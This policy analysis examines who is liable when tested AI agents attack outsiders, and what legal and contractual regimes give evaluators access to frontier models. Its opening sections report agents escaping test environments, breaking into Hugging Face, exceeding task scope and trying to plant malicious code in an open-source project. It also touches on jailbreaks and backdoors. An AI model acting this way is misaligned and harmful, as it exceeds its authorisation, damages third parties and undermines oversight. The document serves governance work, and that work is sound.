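### When a tested agent reaches strangers

A developer can give permission only for its own systems. This limit became important in July 2026, when UK AISI tested the hacking skills of models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the developers' safety filters off. The institute had the developers' cooperation, and no independent researchers were involved.

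According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

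Anthropic and OpenAI could let UK AISI use their models, but they could not consent to an attack on someone else's computer or project, and the maintainer had not agreed to anything. The institute was therefore in much the same legal position as an uninvited tester with respect to everyone except the two developers.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a criminal case would have to identify a person with the necessary state of mind. Lawyers had considered this problem a few days earlier, after agents being tested at OpenAI escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, which appeared to be missing. The firm thinks the agents' acts would probably have broken the CFAA if a human had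 done them.

Section 3 of the British Act looks more promising for a prosecutor. It covers people who are reckless about whether an unauthorised act will impair a computer, and it treats "causing an act to be done" as doing it. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) argues that the person must still know the act is unauthorised. Someone who did not know an agent would attack a third party would lack that knowledge, however careless they were. Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law where someone negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system.

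On this reasoning, UK AISI's staff probably committed no computer misuse offence. Nothing in the institute's report suggests that they wanted the attacks or knew about them while they were happening. UK AISI is also part of a government department, which prosecutors ordinarily cannot charge, though its individual staff have no general immunity. A private evaluator would not have the department's protection from prosecution.

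Järviniemi and colleagues investigated what the model understood, which is separate from what the staff intended. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks an agent's awareness could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but would not settle legal intent. The staff had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so they could hardly have learned anything from the agent's reasoning at the time.

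A civil claim for negligence would be easier to fit into existing law, because it would depend on whether UK AISI had taken reasonable care. Several facts count against the institute:

- It deliberately gave the agents open internet access.
- It did not specifically tell them to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.
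- OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, four days before the agents' unsanctioned actions began.

UK AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. In its favour, such access was common in this kind of testing, and its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, notified GitHub and contacted the people affected. A claimant would still need to show a loss, and the known victims seem to have lost little except time.

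An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without having known about it, but HSF Kramer notes that nobody has tested whether this rule extends to AI agents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly argues in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does, as parents often must for badly behaved children. He holds UK AISI responsible for the July incident because it ran the operation.

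This proposed legal rule has a practical advantage for victims, who may be able to find out who ran an agent but have little chance of working out whether the model, the instructions or the test environment was at fault. The developer may still be partly to blame if it knew about a dangerous tendency and did not warn the tester. A contract could divide the cost between the developer and the tester, but it could not remove the victim's right to sue.

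Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations build or run the test. Anthropic reported four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests. Anthropic and its partner could each argue that the other should have checked the connection. UK AISI would find it harder to make that argument, because it chose to allow internet access.

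HSF Kramer advises organisations that test models to decide who may authorise weaker safeguards and to record the reasons for each authorisation, since any later dispute would probably depend on that record. UK AISI has since promised real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that deliberate internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. An evaluator that now allowed internet access without such precautions would find it much harder to argue that an attack on a third party was unforeseeable.

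## Laws and agreements that give testers a right of access

A developer's consent can make a test of its model lawful, but in most countries the developer can also refuse. The European Union has gone furthest towards removing that choice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that withholds it. American states require disclosure, while the American and British governments test models only by agreement. The table below is ordered from legal requirements to voluntary commitments.

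| Regime | Who may test | What they may demand | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents and access to the model | Once the Act applies to the model | Fines, and possibly loss of the EU market |
| China's generative AI rules | The developer or an outside assessor, with checks by regulators | Test results and technical explanations | Before a public launch | The service can't lawfully launch |
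| California and New York | No outsider has a right to test | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | Around release and at intervals | Fines for failing to disclose |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | The institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Usually before release | No legal penalty |
| White House accord | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |

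### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 tells these developers to evaluate their models, including by red teaming, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to guard against theft. It doesn't say that an outsider must do any of the testing. The Commission's own right to test comes from a separate group of articles:

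- **Article 91 (information).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying.
- **Article 92 (evaluation).** The Commission's AI Office can test the model itself if the information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
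- **Article 93 (measures).** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101 (fines).** A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

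Only the Commission can invoke Article 92, so METR or a university can get access under it only if the Commission appoints them. The article mentions source code but not weights, so a developer could dispute whether it has to provide white-box access.

The Commission can more easily punish a developer for refusing an evaluation than force it to allow one. EU competition officials can enter a company's offices and copy its records, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the AI Office no similar power. Refusing might even help a developer in one respect, because the Commission can order it to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. But the developer would still risk a fine and, under Article 93, the loss of the EU market, which for a large company would probably outweigh the benefit of refusing.

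### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers that sign agree to outside testing, which Article 55 does not require. They must have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

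The Code allows two exceptions. Under one, a developer can do without external evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, so a model with a real advance in dangerous capabilities shouldn't qualify.

The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Few groups can test frontier models, so this exception may sometimes be necessary, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. A developer that uses the exception still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

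Until now each developer has also judged who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July. The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This could be a problem for a firm like Accenture that sells to a developer and depends on its products. The scoring is not final, and the AI Office says its views may change.

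Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The first enforcement cases and the research exemption

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. In August it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October it was looking into the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found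 insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

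On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore used Article 91 but had not announced any model tests under Article 92.

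Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

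The text partly supports each side. Article 2(8) says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that hack a real company are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape from a closed environment does not fit that definition well.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty never covered risks that arise before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. On this reading, a developer that sells a model in the EU must have managed the risks the model posed before its release.

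Much may depend on whether the developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU. If so, the exclusion for work before release hardly applies. The lawyers' objection is strongest for a model that had never been on sale. No court has decided the point.

Even if the Commission wins, it will need people who can run the tests. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Stuart Russell and other signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and the Commission to be ready to take every step from evaluation to fines and removal from the market.

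### China's assessments before launch

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Developers can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. Regulators can demand explanations of the training data and the model, along with technical help for their inspections.

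China's assessment standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. But most of the standard concerns content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass while being highly capable of helping with a cyberattack, because a refusal rate doesn't measure capability. China's rules are stricter than the EU's about timing, but the government learns much less from them about the dangers that frontier evaluators usually look for.

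### What American law has required

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the US government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. It did not give officials a right to run their own tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. Critics doubted that a law about defence production could support a standing duty on AI companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the courts had to decide the question.

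Several states have since passed laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

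An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring yearly audits by an outside firm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 also proposed yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee developers. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

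These laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have overridden them in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

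### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed the most direct American right of access. His bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to frontier models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, objected to the bill and blocked it at the end of September 2026. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner will keep trying.

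The main reason for such a law is that voluntary access can disappear when a developer finds it inconvenient, as UK AISI learned with Mythos 5.1. It would also give testers enough time. Forty-five days is longer than the EU Code's example of 20 business days, and far longer than the few days evaluators have often had.

Cruz has long favoured light regulation. In 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. To those who favour light regulation, a compulsory wait slows American companies while their Chinese competitors carry on, and a board that starts by examining models may end up deciding which ones the public can use.

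The length of the delay depends on the developer's schedule. If the board needed the finished model, and that was normally ready 20 days before launch, the bill would add 25 days. If the board could start on a late checkpoint while the company ran its own tests, the bill might add almost no delay, though someone would have to repeat the important tests on the final version. A developer that releases a new model every two months would notice a 25-day delay, so the objection has some force, but it supports letting the board start early more than it supports denying access.

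The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help, but Trump could veto the bill and has said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

No statute gives CAISI the right to test a company's model. Its parent agency, NIST, develops standards and measurements and doesn't regulate AI companies. CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones with its predecessor in August 2024. A developer can legally refuse to sign or withhold a particular model.

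Trump's June 2026 executive order, which provides a 30-day access period, kept this arrangement. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

A company that can refuse testing might still cooperate with CAISI to avoid trouble elsewhere in the government, since the administration has used export controls against Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6. This pressure can give testers access, but it has no published criteria, deadlines or appeal process, and it depends on who is in favour at the White House.

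UK AISI still relies on developers' consent for access, although the Labour Party promised before it won the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks developers to arrange outside scrutiny themselves. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

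1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

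The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

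The September text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with a government task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

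An auditor hired on the last day of December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. No rule sets a date for it to finish or requires it to publish anything. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract and then receive a critical report a year later, or never. The deadline is still useful because outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor and ask what access the contract gives the auditor.

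### A powerful model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is much better at research than anything it sells. The developer lets 2,000 employees use the model to write code and design its successor, but never offers it to customers and refuses every outsider who asks to test it.

The European Commission could send a request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, but the developer would reply that it has not put the model on the market. The Act's preamble says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product sold to others. Using the model to write the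 code for such a product might qualify, but using it to design a future model looks more like research.

The Commission's case would be stronger if the developer sold another model from the same main training run in the EU, because the guidelines would treat both as versions of one model. If the developer sold nothing in the EU, the threat of losing that market would have little effect.

China's rules would not apply, since they cover only services offered to the Chinese public. Warner's bill would also not cover the model unless the bill counted internal deployment as a release, because its 45-day pre-release period would otherwise never begin. CAISI and UK AISI could only ask for access.

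California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The office would get the developer's own conclusions but could not test the model. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could help expose a misleading summary.

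Signatories of the White House accord promise to have an outside auditor assess their controls. A signatory that kept all outsiders away would break this promise, because the controls cover training as well as deployment. It could keep the promise by letting an auditor inspect its monitoring procedures without giving them access to the model. If it refused even that, the government could not penalize it under the accord.

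The EU has the strongest sanctions, but it is unclear whether its rules cover this model. The accord clearly covers the developer's controls but has no sanctions. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to give testers access when they first use a model above a certain level of capability or computing power internally, instead of when they release it. They would also need to require developers to notify the government, since officials can't ask to test a model they don't know about.

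## Trade secrets, security, delay and other objections from developers

A developer legally required to let testers in would still have reasons to limit what they see and publish. Developers give many of these reasons in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's members, and in OpenAI's November 2025 statement on external testing. Both documents support outside testing, so their objections are mostly about its terms.

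### Trade secrets

The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". A rival might be able to copy an expensive training method after reading a short description of it, and the developer can't undo the disclosure.

Even ordinary use of a model can reveal something about its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used only OpenAI's paid customer interface. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and the models' width, a basic design figure. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

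But any paying customer could have done this, and one layer is far too little to rebuild a model. An evaluator who uses the same interface adds little to a risk the developer already accepts by selling the product. The objection is stronger when evaluators get access to things customers never see, such as the internal measurements and unreleased models used in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

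OpenAI's contracts protect much more than trade secrets. The excerpts it has published treat all outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work on those models, and the contract terms as confidential. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and OpenAI checks their drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can catch real mistakes, but a company whose approval is required can also use it to delay a conclusion it dislikes. A narrower contract could list the kinds of information that are secret and let the tester publish the rest.

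Confidentiality rules also bind the employees who deal with evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

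OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. He describes that communication as his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

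Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. OpenAI did include METR in its November pilot, though with less access than Altman had promised. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say nothing. A written list of what staff may share would protect both them and the company's secrets.

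### Stolen weights and stolen logins

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off. The nearest precedent involving outside researchers is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, soon after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in early 2023. This risk is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but most tests don't need one. Attackers more commonly target an evaluator's logins and records.

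In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server, through an AI-written app with a flaw that turned off the login check. An intruder got an access key by asking one of the agents for it, and over three weeks ran up about $600,000 in usage of publicly available models. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and many error messages, and because the developer had given it free credits with no spending limit.

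In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

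Neither incident involved weights. But METR was already taking precautions, which its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) had described in February. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the people evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions. If sensitive data can still end up in the wrong database at METR, developers have reason to worry about less careful evaluators. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

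Each additional evaluator also gives attackers another target. If each of five evaluators had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). Developers can reduce the damage from a breach by giving each evaluator only what it needs for its tests.

Secrecy also limits what experts can say in public. METR's policy asks staff not to make sweeping comments about developers based on private information. For example, they should avoid saying that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. The policy protects developers, but it can keep some of the people who know most about unreleased models out of public arguments about them.

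### Hazardous findings

An evaluator's report could help an attacker, for example by including a working jailbreak or explaining where a filter fails. The Forum warns that detailed information about safeguards "could enable exploitation".

Security is a good reason to withhold an evaluation's method, but seldom its conclusion. UK AISI can report that it defeated a safeguard, and how many hours that took, without publishing the prompt. Security and openness are harder to reconcile when the evidence itself is dangerous. If an evaluator says that a model gave correct instructions for a weapon, readers can't check the claim without seeing the instructions. A second evaluator with the right clearance could check it instead.

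Evaluators have secrets too, because their test questions may themselves contain hazardous information.

### Delay, staff time and scarce evaluators

The Forum does not complain directly about delayed releases, but it says that open-ended tests and manual attacks on safeguards take substantial time. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week more than the one it replaces. A delay of four weeks, equal to the EU Code's example of 20 business days, would cost the developer up to $200 million. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the delay would be worthwhile for society if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing $20 billion of harm. These figures are invented, but they show why developers might object even to a worthwhile delay, since they would bear most of the cost and get little of the benefit. A developer is also at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have to wait,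 which is an argument for applying the same rule to all developers.

Evaluators can do some of the work before the final model is ready. The Forum says reviews of a developer's testing methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change those methods.

The Forum also says that fully repeating a developer's tests takes "substantial time and computational resources that impose real costs", so assessors more often repeat only tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Staff time may be the scarcer resource, because the researchers who can explain the data are often busy building the next model.

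A useful investigation can be short. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total. That is a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size, but the investigation left out earlier episodes during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

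The last objection is that few organisations can carry out what the Forum calls "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose assessments". This is true, but developers partly control how many can. The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can handle privileged access before they get it, which is hard for a group that has never had any. A developer could start such a group on low-risk work and extend its access as it gains experience. Money is less of an obstacle for well-funded groups such as METR, but training skilled people takes longer than raising funds. Until more people are trained, evaluators should concentrate on the most capable models and the most serious risks.

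### RUSI's security framework

"Security risk" covers several different dangers, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, separate them into seven:

- **Model theft:** copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's outputs
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about how the developer trained a model to build a similar one
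- **Model manipulation:** altering the model or corrupting its training data
- **Safety bypass:** getting round the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak
- **Accidental exposure:** releasing sensitive information by mistake
- **Credential compromise:** stealing an evaluator's login
- **Access persistence:** using a login that still works after the project has ended

The framework then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attack would be much harder without it. The table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the framework gives none.

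| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High |

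Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Developers can contain much of this danger by letting testers change only a separate copy on the developer's own servers.

The framework also matches precautions to each risk. For example, if an evaluator wants to fine-tune a model to test its knowledge of biology, the developer could provide an isolated copy and a login that expires automatically. The contract could require the evaluator to report any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. They also suggest checking an evaluator's security before granting access.

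Google funded the project. The framework does not cover government testers, and it presents its ratings as indicative. The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and expert workshops. Many of the real examples, such as the theft of customer data through a company's chatbot, did not involve evaluators. The framework can therefore help a developer decide which precautions a request needs, but it can't show how often outside testing leads to a theft.

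### Ways to give access and keep secrets

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to the developer's servers | Weights | Building tools for deeper tests | Routine for prompts, rare for internals |
| Secure room | Weights and internal documents | Travel, supervision and unfamiliar equipment | On-site work at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Confidential computing | Weights and test questions | Legal agreements and code review | First reported in November 2026 |
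| Staged disclosure | Users, while the developer fixes a flaw | The public has to wait | Used for flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent |
| Time-limited redaction | Secrets that lose value over time | Readers have to wait for the evidence | Mainly a proposal |

When testers work through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the tester's login allows only the agreed functions. For GPT-5, OpenAI also agreed, where necessary, not to keep outside testers' data, which helps protect the testers' questions.

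In a secure room at the company, the tester works on a computer that can't send files out, and the company checks any notes before they leave. The company can show the tester documents it would never email, but the tester has to rely on the company's equipment. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR's investigation at OpenAI in 2026 showed that at least short visits are practical.

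**Confidential computing.** This method lets two parties run a test together without seeing each other's secrets:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test questions.
2. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
3. A protected area of the computer, called a secure enclave, proves that it is running exactly that program.
4. Both sides release their decryption keys to the enclave, which runs the test.
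5. Only the agreed results leave the enclave.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried this using biology questions, with help from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) reports the first evaluation of this kind on a "frontier class" commercial model. By then, legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck.

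The method has not yet been extended to the largest models, which need many connected machines. Both sides also have to trust whoever supplies the enclave's software. *Double Blind Evals* used Google's Confidential Space, whose finished builds outsiders cannot exactly reproduce from the public source code, so a rival developer would have to place some trust in Google. It is also unclear how well existing chips would withstand a determined attack, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

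These tests only question a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, would extend the method to the model's internal computations. Evaluators would receive measurements of those computations through a standard interface but never see the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they could take away. According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use.

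Limiting how much data can leave the enclave would protect a model's weights better than it would protect trade secrets. If the weights filled one terabyte and only 100 megabytes could leave each day, smuggling out a full copy would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. However, a useful fact about how the developer trained the model might fit in one sentence. An enclave also would not have prevented the redactions in METR's November assessment, because the findings themselves were sensitive.

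In staged disclosure, the evaluator tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes after the developer has fixed it or after a set deadline, whichever comes sooner. Without the deadline, a developer could delay publication by never finishing the repair. Staged disclosure works well for flaws that a developer can fix quickly, as OpenAI did when CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions. A dangerous capability may have no quick fix, so the government may need to know about it long before it is safe to publish the details.

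Under **time-limited redaction**, the developer removes a passage and gives a reason, and the passage becomes public on a set date unless the developer can justify a longer delay. This would address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, because a method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, but exempts trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Most models stop being frontier models within two years, so a shorter limit would be more useful, especially if someone other than the developer decided whether to extend it.

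## How medicines are tested and approved, and how far the comparison holds

Drug companies also guard valuable secrets, but they must show a new medicine's test results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it in the United States. The FDA reviews the results and can keep the drug off the market. Some scientists and politicians want a similar rule for frontier models.

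### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising substance in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review these. It can delay or stop the trials with a "clinical hold", for example if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The trials then have three phases, which the FDA describes in *Step 3*.

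| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying these rates gives about 6%, so roughly 94 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials fail along the way.

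The company then applies to sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must include reports on every study, and the agency normally takes 6 to 10 months to review a complete application. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or missing data. The FDA can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more studies. It approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in the 2024 financial year in the first round of review.

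The standard of evidence can change. The FDA used to expect two large trials by default, but Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would usually be enough if other evidence supported it. The change was smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had reached the market with one such trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

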